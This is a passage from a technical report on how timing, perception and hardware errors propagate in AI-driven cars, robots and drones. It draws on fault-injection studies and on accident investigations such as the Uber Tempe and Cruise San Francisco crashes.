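If the software discards late data, the delay becomes an omission for the receiver. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues describe two policies for a computation that overruns. Under "Kill", the scheduler stops it and starts the next one on time, so one result is missing. Under "Skip-Next", the scheduler lets the late computation finish and skips the next one, so one result is late and the following one is missing.

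Standard software can also drop jobs without anyone having chosen that policy. *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* ran tasks that represented four cameras, two lidars and an inertial sensor on one core of a Raspberry Pi computer. At loads of 60% to 90%, the standard ROS 2 schedulers repeatedly dropped jobs, in some cases 10% of them. A modified scheduler dropped none. At a 10% loss, a camera that sends 20 frames a second would lose two frames a second, which a tracker could make up for only if the lost frames were spread out.

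Discarding late data makes the error easier to detect, but if every result is late, the system receives nothing. Huang and colleagues tested ORION, a driving network that took 1,020 ms to produce each plan, under shorter deadlines. It missed every deadline, and the simulated car never left the start.

Unequal delays cause a different problem when the car combines data from several sensors. Jiang, Luo and colleagues, in *Analysis and Optimization of Worst-Case Time Disparity in Cause-Effect Chains*, calculate the maximum time difference between the measurements used for one output. Suppose camera data are between 60 and 175 ms old when they reach the fusion software, and lidar data between 30 and 80 ms old. The worst case pairs the oldest camera data with the newest lidar data, a difference of 145 ms. At 20 m/s, the two sensors' positions for the same van then differ by 2.9 m, and the software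 may treat the van as two objects.

Running a component more often does not necessarily reduce the worst-case difference between measurement times. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, running an intermediate task every 10 ms instead of every 30 ms leaves that difference unchanged. They instead propose buffers of suitable sizes, which bring the measurement times closer together, but a buffer on the faster path makes that path's data older.

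### Latency measured in driving software

The choice of neural network can affect latency far more than the rest of the software does. Huang and colleagues measured 63 to 85 ms per plan for conventional driving networks on an otherwise idle graphics processor. Newer models that process language or predict future video took 0.49 to 4.1 seconds.

The choice of scheduler can change latency by tens of milliseconds. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) used a benchmark that imitates the structure of Autoware, the open-source driving system, and measured the latency from the lidars to the component that estimates collisions. The standard scheduler stayed within the 100 ms deadline. Schedulers that prioritized urgent work kept the worst case below 25 ms, an improvement of 63%. The benchmark simulates the application, so these figures do not describe a complete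 car.

Hardware settings also affect latency. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) reports experiments in which variable processor speeds and hyperthreading, which lets one core run two tasks at once, increased end-to-end latency. Both features are meant to save energy or get more work done, and a team could easily leave them on.

### Experiments that add delay

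Two studies from 2026 deliberately lengthened the delay and measured how well the car drove. Weng and Yun delayed the commands of a network that drives from a single camera in the CARLA driving simulator, with 12 runs per configuration. Huang and colleagues delayed the plans of the LTF network on their real car, which drove at no more than 4 m/s along a 143 m route with a right turn.

| Study | Shortest delay reported here | Intermediate delay | Longest delay |
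|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and Yun | 100 ms: at least 92% of routes completed | 150 ms: collisions rise sharply | 200 ms: at most 8% completed |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.5 s added: 3 of 3 trips completed | 1.0 s added: 3 of 3 completed | 2.0 s added: 0 of 2 completed |

These results do not support a single safe limit for all cars, partly because the distance a car travels during a delay depends on its speed. With one second added, the plan in use on the real car was 2.34 seconds old, which is 9.4 m of travel at 4 m/s. At 20 m/s, a car covers that distance in 0.47 seconds. At delays of 100 ms and above, Weng and Yun also lengthened the interval between commands to match the delay, so at 200 ms the car received five commands a second instead of 20. The longer interval may have caused some of the collapse.

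Another reason is the type of data that arrives late. A command such as "steer 5° left" suits one moment, whereas a plan describes a path for the next few seconds, which a controller can follow using the car's current position. In simulation, Huang and colleagues gave a network called SimLingo a 500 ms deadline, shorter than its computing time, and repeated the last command whenever the next was late. The car collided on 80% to 90% of routes. When they instead froze the camera image for up to 1 or 3 seconds but kept speed and position current, collisions stayed near the normal rate.

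This contrast is useful, but the freezes came in random bursts, while the missed deadlines came from a network that was too slow throughout. The road test is also less clear, because with DriveVA the safety driver took over at almost the same rate in both modes: three times in 6.1 minutes when the car followed plans and four times in 7.4 minutes when it held commands. At 5.4 km/h, the car may have been too slow for the difference to show much.

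Delay can reduce a car's safety margin even when the car completes every trip. The real car finished all its trips with and without one second of added delay, but its fast steering movements reached 40° per second with the delay, compared with 25° per second without it. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also tested delay, among other errors. Information that arrived 20 simulation cycles late did not significantly change the odds of an accident, but it brought the car 0.95 m closer to the nearest vehicle. A delay of 40 cycles tripled the odds of an accident.

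The network processes smaller images faster, but Weng and Yun found that it then ran more red lights. They therefore used small images on most of the route and full-size ones near traffic lights. At the same maximum delay, red-light violations fell from 42 to 15. The software got the locations of the lights from the simulator; on a real road, it would need a map.

In *SWIFT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a slow model without making the car wait for it. A large video model runs in the background and updates its description of the scene once a second, while a small network adds the current camera images to every decision. A decision takes 0.11 seconds, but an update takes 0.94 seconds. By the formula for data age, which adds the period to the response time, the description can be almost 1.94 seconds old before the next one replaces it. They trained the large model to anticipate the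 next two seconds, which covers this delay.

That training seems important. Huang and colleagues tried three add-on programs that let existing networks plan in the background. Two failed before completing a route, and with the third, the car collided on every route.

### When a missed deadline matters

Xu and colleagues argue that the harm from a missed deadline depends on what the car is doing. They propose measuring this harm by how far the car departs from the path it would have followed if every computation had finished on time.

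Suppose the brake controller misses three deadlines in a row, a gap of 150 ms. On a straight, empty road, repeating the last command changes almost nothing. If the car should have started braking for the van, it starts 3 m too late. If it is already braking at 8 m/s², repeating the last command keeps the brakes on. Sending zero instead releases them, and the car ends the gap 1.2 m/s faster than it should. Repeating the last command is worse in a swerve, because the car keeps turning after it should have straightened.

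*LAVQA* (2025), a study of cars that share decisions with a person, compared three traffic situations. With 100 ms of latency, the system detected a growing collision risk 0.12 seconds late when merging, 0.18 in a right turn and 0.22 in a left turn. With 300 ms or more in the right turn, it never rated the risk as high before the collision. The same latency can therefore have different effects in different situations, but the figures do not rank manoeuvres in general because the situations differ in speed and geometry.

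Engineers can write such tolerance into a requirement as a weakly-hard constraint, which limits the pattern of missed deadlines, much as Czarnecki and Kuwajima's method limits patterns of missed frames. One form allows at most a given number of misses in a row. With a limit of three, the controller could still meet only one deadline in every four. Another form rules this out by requiring at least m successes in every k attempts, such as 17 in 20. A car may need both, with stricter numbers for braking than for cruising.

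### Why the worst case is hard to bound

All these calculations need a worst-case execution time, the longest a program can run when nothing interrupts it. For a simple control program, engineers can find the longest path through the code and add up the time for each step. A typical detector does almost the same arithmetic for every image, so the path is easy to find, but it is hard to determine how long each step can take on hardware shared with other programs.

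Xu and colleagues point to caches, pipelines and layers of memory. A cache is a small, fast memory, and if another program has replaced the network's data there, the processor must fetch it again from slower memory. *Reducing End-to-End Latency of Cause-Effect Chains with Shared Cache Analysis* (2026) calculates separate worst-case times for different runs of the same task, because each run can meet different interference. That analysis covers ordinary processor cores. Graphics processors, which run most large networks, are harder to analyse because manufacturers publish little about how the chips divide their time between programs. Some steps, such as removing duplicate boxes, also take longer when the scene is a crowded street.

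Laboratory measurements are not enough to establish how long a network will take to run in a car. Huang and colleagues ran five networks in both settings, with the same model of graphics processor, the same weights and the same inputs. The computing time differed by more than 10% for three of the five. Under the car's standard workload, three exceeded the 1.2-second deadline.

A bound that allows for every possible interference may be far longer than any delay that occurs in the car, and a design based on it would leave most of the processor's capacity unused. The average delay is too lenient a measure. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) argues for reporting the whole distribution of delays, because the slowest responses often determine whether a racing car stays stable. Huang and colleagues compare the 95th percentile with the deadline.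 At 20 frames per second, a system that only just passes that test still has one late frame a second on average. If a crowded street overloads the processor, the late frames are likely to be consecutive.

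## Fault injection experiments on AI-driven vehicles and robots

The delay experiments are an example of fault injection, in which engineers deliberately put errors into a system or a simulation of it and record what happens. This lets them test an error model directly. For example, if the model includes a path from a missed detection to late braking, they can suppress a detection and measure when the brakes come on.

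### How an injection campaign works

An engineer chooses where to put the error, such as in the messages from the tracker to the planner, and sets its type, size, start and duration. The engineer runs the simulation with and without the error from the same starting conditions, then compares collisions, closest distances or broken safety rules between the two runs. This is repeated for many combinations of settings.

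The Error Library's types can serve as injection operators, which are small programs that alter a stream of messages. As before, sᵢ is message i, with value vᵢ and delivery time δᵢ, and ε is an empty item. An operator for a transient omission of n messages, starting at message a, is

s′ᵢ = ε if a ≤ i < a + n; otherwise s′ᵢ = sᵢ

In the running example, the van is 60 − i metres away at message i. Suppose the planner brakes fully when a message gives the van's distance as 25 m or less, and otherwise keeps the car's speed constant. Without an injected error, the planner brakes at message 35 and the car just stops in time.

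| Error type | Change to each affected message | Messages affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient omission | s′ᵢ = ε | 10 to 29 | None: the car brakes at 25 m |
| Transient omission | s′ᵢ = ε | 30 to 39 | The car brakes at 20 m and hits the van at 8.9 m/s |
| Value error | v′ᵢ = vᵢ + 8 m | 30 to 39 | The same |
| Value error | v′ᵢ = vᵢ + 80 m | 30 to 39 | The same |
| Late delivery | δ′ᵢ = δᵢ + 200 ms | 30 to 39 | The car brakes at 21 m and hits the van at 8 m/s |

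The longer omission is harmless because it ends before the car needs to brake. An offset of 80 m is no more harmful than one of 8 m, since either keeps the reading above 25 m until message 40. When a fault starts matters most, because a ten-message omission causes a collision only if it begins between messages 26 and 35. If an hour of driving contains one such approach, a ten-message omission that starts at random has a 10 in 72,000, or 1 in 7,200, chance of causing a crash.

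### Early campaigns and the search for dangerous moments

Researchers at the University of Illinois built some of the first fault-injection tools for self-driving software. In *AVFI*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues used software changes to imitate hardware errors in a vehicle's sensors, processors and memory. According to the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), their next tool, *Kayotee*, could also flip bits directly in the processors and trace how errors spread or disappeared in a closed-loop simulation.

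*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes their third tool, DriveFI, which searches for the moments when an error would be dangerous. DriveFI calculates a "safety potential", the distance the car can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop. In the running example, this falls from 35 m to zero as the car approaches the van. A Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the parts of the driving software influence one another, predicts which errors would reduce a positive safety potential to zero or less. DriveFI then injects those errors in a simulator.

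In one example, a car travels at 33.5 m/s on a highway when another vehicle changes lanes in front of it, which cuts the safety potential from 20 m to 2 m. DriveFI raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment, and the car crashes.

The researchers tested driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. They listed 98,400 possible errors, each of which set a module's output to its minimum or maximum, and estimated that simulating them all would take 615 days. The Bayesian network selected 561 of these errors in under four hours, and 460 of them caused hazards in the simulator. Those 460 all came from 68 of the 7,200 scenes (a scene is one camera frame). Injecting 5,000 random errors over several weeks caused no hazards.

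That contrast exaggerates the benefit of choosing errors carefully. At least 460 of the 98,400 listed errors were hazardous, so 5,000 random picks from the same list should have included about 23 hazardous ones. The random campaign must have used mostly milder errors. It included single-bit flips in the graphics processor, but only 1.93% of these flips changed a driving command without crashing the software, and the car recovered every time. Another 7.35% of injections crashed or froze the software, which a backup computer can detect.

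A system masks an error when the error has no visible effect on the system's behaviour. Jha and colleagues give three reasons why masking was so common. The software recalculated its output 60 to 100 times a second, so a wrong result was soon replaced. Filters that combined sensor data and smoothed the driving commands weakened sudden changes. Finally, most scenes left a large enough safety margin to tolerate a mistake.

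Earlier studies had found that hardware errors corrupted the output of individual neural networks in up to 20% of cases. Both this figure and the 1.93% can be right, because those studies measured errors at the network's output, and the rest of the driving software can still mask them. Whether an error is masked also depends on where in the network it occurs. *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software* searched the networks of two driving systems for their most sensitive points and found that brief errors there could cause accidents.

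### False perceptions at an intersection

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, the study in which a 40-cycle delay tripled the odds of an accident, injected six types of error between perception and control. It calls them all hallucinations, whatever their cause. Procter and Feiler also classified errors by their effects in the Error Library.

The simulated car had to cross a one-way street at an intersection without traffic lights. Five vehicles with right of way approached at up to 54 km/h, and the car's controller had to find a gap between them. The traffic ran in the OpenDS driving simulator and the controller ran in MATLAB. The experiment included 8,695 baseline runs and 9,661 runs with fault injection switched on, all with ordinary sensor noise.

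The table gives the odds of a collision relative to the baseline. Odds are the probability of a collision divided by the probability of no collision.

| Injected error | Error Library type | Collision odds relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle missing | Omission | 5.20 |
| Part of the view blocked | Omission | 4.92 |
| Positions rotated around the car | Value error | 2.52 |
| Nonexistent vehicle added | Commission | 2.23 |
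| Information delayed by 20 or 40 cycles | Late delivery | 1.81 |
| Distances to the intersection too long or too short | Value error | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Because only about 1% of baseline runs ended in a collision, more than 90% of runs with a missing vehicle still ended without one. The same error could be dangerous or harmless depending on the traffic. When a missed or false detection targeted the first vehicle, the odds of a collision were 6.09 times the baseline, but they fell to 0.24 times when it targeted the third. Rotating the perceived positions 25° to the right raised the odds to 7.23 times the baseline, while rotating them to the left made no significant difference at any tested angle.

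The effect of rotations to the right, the dangerous direction, depended on their size. A 5° rotation had no significant effect, while 10° raised the odds of a collision to 4.14 times the baseline and 20° to 5.27 times. Distance errors of up to 100% had no significant effect on collisions, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that such errors are harmless.

The study also compared intermittent errors, which could appear in any cycle, with permanent ones, which lasted for the whole run. The odds of a collision were 2.34 times the baseline with intermittent errors and 3.86 times with permanent ones. The second figure understates the danger of permanent errors because, on average, only about 18% of the runs in that condition contained one. The software decided once, at the start of each run, whether to inject the error, with a probability of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. A rough calculation suggests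 that 15% to 20% of the runs with a permanent error ended in a collision.

The study's second measure, the closest distance between the car and another vehicle, is doubtful for the same reason. The average distance was 8.62 m in the baseline and 1.73 m shorter in the permanent condition. But if 82% of those runs contained no error, the average could have fallen by at most 18%, or about 1.6 m, even if the car had touched another vehicle in every remaining run. Something else probably differed between the two sets of runs, so the reported reduction of 0.95 m with a 20-cycle delay is also doubtful. The collision results are more believable because the odds of a collision rose with the injection probability, from no significant change at 1% and 5% to 8.53 times the baseline at 50%. The researchers recommend that future studies report how many errors were activated.

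The test used a simple rule-based controller and took positions from the simulator instead of from a neural network's detections. It therefore measured how well one controller copes with wrong information at one intersection. The analysis also left out how often the car failed to cross. A car that waits forever for a nonexistent vehicle to pass never collides, so the results may understate the effect of false detections.

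### Errors in robot arms

In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a two-armed robot in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a physical system. The robot performed six tasks, such as passing a block from one hand to the other and opening a microwave. One of two learned controllers, ACT or RDT, ran the robot at a time. ACT uses camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and RDT also uses a written instruction.

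For each of EAST's eight operators, the table shows the results of 200 runs and the Error Library type that seems closest. An exposed run is one in which the robot met the situation the error was meant to create.

| Operator | Closest Error Library type | Exposed runs | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the target in the image | Value error | 75% | 42.5% |
| Delete the target from the instruction | Value error | 83% | 33.5% |
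| Swap roles in the instruction | Value error | 83% | 33.5% |
| Move an object | None | 58% | 34% |
| Change an object's friction | None | 83% | 34% |
| Override a gripper command | Value error | 51.5% | 38% |
| Delay one arm's commands | Late delivery | 81.5% | 34% |
| Release an object at the wrong moment in a handover | Early delivery | 100% | 100% |

Operators that move an object or change its friction alter the environment but leave every message correct. In ISO 21448 terms, they create possible triggering conditions, so a test of an EMV2 model should separate them from errors.

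EAST checks separately whether the requested change took place, whether the robot encountered its consequences, and whether the robot then broke a safety rule. For example, a change to a handover tests nothing if the robot drops the block before the handover begins. Of the 1,600 runs with an injected error, 699 had a safety violation. In another 531, the robot met the challenge without a violation, and in the remaining 370 it failed the task without breaking a safety rule. Each run also had a control in which the injection changed nothing, and no control produced a false report of a violation.

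The results by operator give limited information about the effect of each error. Deleting a word from an instruction, making an object slippery and delaying an arm have little in common, yet each led to violations in about a third of runs. The tasks and controllers may have determined most of the outcomes, whichever error was present. The 600 runs without injected errors don't rule this out. EAST recorded no safety failures in them, but its definition of a safety failure requires exposure to an injected challenge, so a robot that dropped an object in these runs might not have been counted. The 100% violation rate for the handover is partly a result of the error chosen, because releasing an object before the other hand is ready is nearly a violation in itself.

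Another experiment compared ways of choosing which errors to inject. EAST's method covered all 74 combinations of task, controller and operator, while random choice among valid errors covered between 59 and 63. But random choice found more distinct patterns of failure, 39 compared with EAST's 27. Random injection worked much better here than it did for DriveFI, probably because every candidate error targeted an object, command or event that mattered to the task.

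The most useful result is that a test recording only task completion would have missed 45% of the unsafe runs. Across the three methods that injected errors in this experiment, 627 runs had a safety violation, and the robot still completed its task in 281 of them. In one of those 281 runs, the instruction "place the container on the plate" became "place the plate on the container". The robot released an object in the wrong place but later met the original goal. The violation appears at the first position in the execution log, which is surprisingly early because the robot must pick up an object before releasing it, so the safety check may have been too sensitive.

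### Bit flips in robot models

Lowering a chip's voltage saves energy, but it also slows the signals inside. If a signal has not settled when the chip reads it, some bits of the result may be wrong. Chip designers call this a timing error, but in the Error Library's terms it causes a value error, because the wrong number can still arrive on time.

Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CREATE*, studied how random bit flips affect JARVIS-1, an AI agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Its planner, a large language model, divides a task such as making a stone pickaxe into subtasks. Its controller, a much smaller network, then chooses each action. The researchers flipped bits in the results of the networks' calculations and repeated each trial at least 100 times.

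The planner's success rate collapsed when about one bit in 50 million was wrong. The controller's success rate fell noticeably only at about one in 10,000, an error rate 5,000 times higher, even though the controller does roughly 19 times as much arithmetic over 1,000 steps as the planner does in a single run.

One reason for the difference is that the planner's mistakes can last longer. A wrong plan can misdirect the agent for up to 600 steps before the system calls the planner again, whereas the controller chooses a new action at every step, and several actions may be acceptable.

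The other reason is that some of the language model's internal numbers are far larger than the rest. A step called normalisation rescales each set of numbers using their average and spread, so a single large error can distort the whole set. In one example, an error moved the average from 5.36 to 9.93. In a similar example from the controller, where the numbers are more even, the spread changed only from 7.05 to 7.21.

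The controller's tolerance of errors also depended on what the agent was doing. Errors did little harm while the agent searched for a tree, because a step in a slightly different direction hardly matters. The same errors could make it fail to chop the tree down, which requires a precise series of strikes. Performance declined more gradually on tasks involving animals, which move unpredictably, than on chopping wood or mining stone.

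Xie and colleagues prevented much of the damage with a circuit that replaces any result outside the normal range with zero. Zero is usually wrong too, but it is closer to the correct value than a huge number. With one bit in 100,000 wrong, this check raised the planner's success rate from 0% to 85% on a task with wooden tools and from 0% to 83% on one with stone tools. The circuit would add about 0.1% to the chip's area and power use. The check misses errors within the normal range, so they also transformed the planner's weights to spread out its largest numbers. With both measures, the planner still succeeded in 85.6% of trials on the stone task when one bit in 100 was wrong.

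Together with a method that raises the voltage at critical steps, these changes cut the energy used for computing by an average of 40.6% without lowering success rates. Four other robot models also used less energy. The experiments were all simulations, including the chip, and assumed that memory errors were already under control. They also measured success rather than safety, and the EAST results are a reason for caution because a robot could keep its success rate at a lower voltage and still handle objects less safely.

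### Why some errors did harm and others disappeared

The driving software in the DriveFI study masked nearly all bit flips, while the Minecraft planner failed at a very low error rate. This is partly because DriveFI's random campaign injected isolated errors, whereas CREATE's errors recurred throughout the calculation. The systems also differ in how long they use each result. Driving software that replaces its output 60 times a second is much more like CREATE's controller, which also tolerated many errors, than the Minecraft planner. A car whose language model chose a route or manoeuvre once every few seconds could be as vulnerable as that planner, even if its steering software masked almost every error.

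How long an error lasts and the situation it occurs in therefore often matter more than its size, as in the braking example. But size matters when it determines whether the error crosses a threshold. An offset of 1 m, unlike one of 8 m, would barely delay braking for the van. Large errors were also much worse than small ones in the language model.

No ranking of error types holds for all systems. In the intersection experiment, omissions were the most harmful errors and delays were among the least. In EAST, delaying an arm led to safety violations about as often as most other injected faults did, and an early release always led to one. An arm must coordinate with objects and often with another arm, while the car only had to choose a gap between vehicles that moved predictably. The studies also counted different outcomes, since dropping a block breaks a safety rule but causes no collision.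 These results can help a team decide what to test on its own system, but neither ranking should be copied into that system's fault tree.

### What injection can establish

Fault injection is a good way to check the paths and sinks in an error model. Suppose an engineer declares that the tracker stops omissions of up to five frames. A test can remove five consecutive detections of the van and check whether the van stays in the tracker's output. If it disappears even once, the declaration is wrong. If it stays, the test supports the declaration only for similar scenes and patterns of missing frames. The test must also confirm that the van was in view and that the detector would otherwise have reported it, which is why EAST's separate check for exposure is valuable.

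A positive result shows that an error can travel along a path, but not how often it will in service. Suppose a missed vehicle leads to a collision in 5% of cases, and late data in 1%. If late data occur ten times as often as missed vehicles, they cause twice as many collisions. A campaign with realistic scenes can estimate the two percentages, but the relative frequency of the errors has to come from road data or component tests. DriveFI seeks out dangerous moments, so its hit rate of 460 in 561 measures how well it selects errors. Using that rate as a failure probability would greatly overstate the risk.

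A fault injection campaign tests only the errors it injects. DriveFI injected only minimum and maximum values, so it could not show the effect of a reading that drifts slowly from the true value. Injecting an error between perception and control tests how the planner responds, but does not show whether a dirty lens, for example, would ever produce that error.

*A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* examined 160 papers and code repositories and found gaps between the failures that AI systems suffer and the faults that injection tools can simulate. It attributes these gaps partly to tool developers making too little use of failure reports. The survey covers AI systems in general, including online services, but the case for using failure reports applies just as well to cars and robots. Engineers who start from recorded failures are less likely to devote a test campaign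 to errors chosen only because they are easy to program.

### Combining injection with formal methods

*Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems* (Farooqui and Sangchoolie, 2023) proposes combining fault injection with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a model of a system meets its requirements. Fault injection can test the actual software, but only in the cases someone tries, while formal methods can cover every case in a model that may omit something that matters in the real system.

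They suggest five ways to do so. Engineers could use injection results to improve fault analysis at the design stage. They could have a program learn a model of the faulty system by experimenting with a simulator, and then analyse that model. They could use formal specifications to choose which errors to inject. They could extend falsification, an automated search for inputs that make a system break a requirement, to include faulty inputs. Finally, they could describe injections in a formal language so that others can repeat them exactly.

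Using specifications to choose errors seems the most practical of these, because many teams could start with models they already have. In the wheel brake study, model checking showed that an inverted pedal signal could lock all the wheels. An engineer could inject that signal into the real brake software and check whether it behaves as the model predicts. If it doesn't, either the model or the software needs correcting.

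Farooqui and Sangchoolie tried two approaches on a simulation of one car following another on a 750 m, three-lane road. One used a solver to look for faulty settings that would break a requirement, such as avoiding collisions. The other tried to learn a model of the simulation automatically. Both ran into state-space explosion, in which the number of situations to consider grows too fast for a computer to handle, and the learning program often failed to finish.

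The number of possible states grows quickly as a model includes more cars and faults. If a model records each car's position to the nearest metre, its lane, and its speed from 0 to 36 m/s in whole numbers, one car has about 83,000 possible states and two cars have almost 7 billion. Adding a fault that may begin at any moment and last for any length of time multiplies the number further. A coarser model would be manageable, but the researchers found that less detailed models were little help in choosing injections. They had not found a suitable level of detail when they published the paper.

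## What accident investigations show about error propagation

Unlike the errors in fault injection, those in accidents are not chosen in advance, so accidents are a useful test of whether the error types fit real events and whether an architecture model could have included the path to harm.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian with changing labels

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo, had approached at about 45 mph (20 m/s), the speed of the car in the running example. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the vehicle's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists each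 change in how the software classified her and predicted her path.

| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
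| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software assigned her the wrong class, which is a value error. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions before predicting her path. In the Error Library's terms, the value error became an omission, because the prediction step no longer received the history it needed. Without that history, the software predicted she would stay where she was, another value error, and the planner did not brake for her.

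The next error was in timing. When the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the system was designed only to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

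Removing the delay would not have been enough, because the earlier errors had already used up most of the time for stopping. The software also limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by only 5 m/s² each second (5 m/s³). A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h, or to about 37 km/h with the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later.

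The planner could not have detected the first wrong label from that label alone, since a vehicle on a road is plausible. But the sequence of labels was implausible, because a vehicle does not turn into a bicycle, and the successive positions showed something crossing the road. A check for repeated changes of class could therefore have detected the problem on board several seconds before impact.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision. That version also classified the pedestrian correctly from 88 m away, so the simulation does not isolate the benefit of keeping her earlier positions. The simulation also tested the software on the same crash that prompted the changes.

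An architecture error model could have represented how a misclassification led to a missing brake command, if the engineers had recorded the rule about discarding history. It could also have shown that a safeguard was missing. Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its system active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph (16 km/h) before impact in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

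Other links required knowledge from outside the model. The software's design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber's test operators routinely met them. This is an insufficiency of specification under ISO 21448. The person supervising the car was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash. Uber had also stopped using a second operator about five months before the crash. Modelling the operator as an error sink would have hidden the danger, because people are poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails.

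### San Francisco, 2023: a wrong impact and a wrong map

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then moved again with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise had hired both firms, so their work lacks the independence of a government investigation such as one by the NTSB.

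The taxi had tracked the pedestrian correctly until the Nissan hit her. Tracking then became intermittent, which is a transient omission. Just before the taxi reached her, the lidars that supplied its collision detector could clearly detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. Two value errors followed, as the resulting track put her in the wrong position and the collision detector classified the impact as being on the taxi's side instead of its front.

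A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software's response to a side impact was to stop in the outermost lane. Although the taxi was already in that lane, its map had the wrong label for the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position as a stopping place.

In a fault tree, these two value errors belong under an AND gate. If the value for either the impact or the lane edge had been correct, the taxi would probably have stayed stopped. Instead, it moved off less than a tenth of a second after stopping, which is a commission error. It dragged the pedestrian about 6 m at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

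The taxi stopped because a mismatch between its wheel speeds put it into a degraded state. This safeguard worked without detecting the person, but the taxi did not come to its final stop until almost nine seconds after the first impact.

The taxi already had data that conflicted with a side impact. It had started to brake because it detected occupied space directly ahead. One of its cameras showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Checking the supposed side impact against these data could have exposed the error before the taxi moved.

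An architecture model could have shown that the collision detector depended on the same tracking that had just failed. This matters because losing a track can contribute to a collision and then mislead the component that chooses the response. The model could also have included the map label as a second source of errors, but finding that the label was wrong at this location would have required checking the map itself.

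In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, which is based on the two published reports, Koopman (2024) also criticises the operating policy, arguing that the taxi should have waited for remote staff before moving because it had struck something that its own software treated as a possible person. The staff connected within about five seconds, but the taxi was already pulling over. Engineers can use an architecture model to compare the delays, but someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable to block traffic while the taxi waits.

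Koopman starts the chain of events earlier than Exponent does. About 4.8 seconds before the taxi's impact, the paths its software predicted for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them. The software checked only whether either path would conflict with the taxi's own, so it did not use this information. The Error Library has no obvious type for this failure, which can occur without any message being missing, wrong or late. The gap was in the specification of how the planner should use the predictions.

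Neither this investigation nor the one in Tempe found that a hardware or software failure had caused the crash. A program that checked only for broken sensors or missing messages would have been little help in either case.

### Oregon, 2024: drones that shut down in the air

Two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed four minutes apart during tests in Oregon in December 2024. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's account of NTSB documents, faulty lidar readings caused the software to register that the drones had landed, and it cut power to the propellers at 217 and 183 feet (66 and 56 m).

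An incorrect lidar reading (a value error) led to a false "landed" state (another value error), and then to a shutdown command that should not have been sent (a commission error). This account involves no learned component, but the same errors could spread in the same way in a drone that used a neural network to recognise the ground.

Whether the first error was detectable depends partly on how the readings changed. A fall from 66 m to almost zero between two readings would be a bounded value change, which a simple check could catch. A gradual decline would look more like a normal descent, although comparing it with an independent height measurement could reveal the error.

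Earlier drone models had such a second source of evidence. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* describes "squat switches", metal prongs that physically confirmed a landing, which Amazon had removed. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*, a reprint of the Bloomberg article, attributes the claim that a backup sensor might have prevented the crashes to three people, not to the NTSB. The claim is plausible because two drones failing in the same way within minutes suggests a common cause. That cause might also have affected a second lidar of the same kind, but it would have been less likely to affect a contact switch, which works on a different principle.

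An architecture model could have shown that, without the switches, false lidar readings could affect the propellers unchecked. It would not have shown that a software update had made the lidar more likely to give false readings unless someone had tested the update and revised the model.

Bloomberg identified rain as the trigger, but according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The types of error and how they propagated are the same whether or not rain was the trigger.

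### Three Mile Island: a command mistaken for a position

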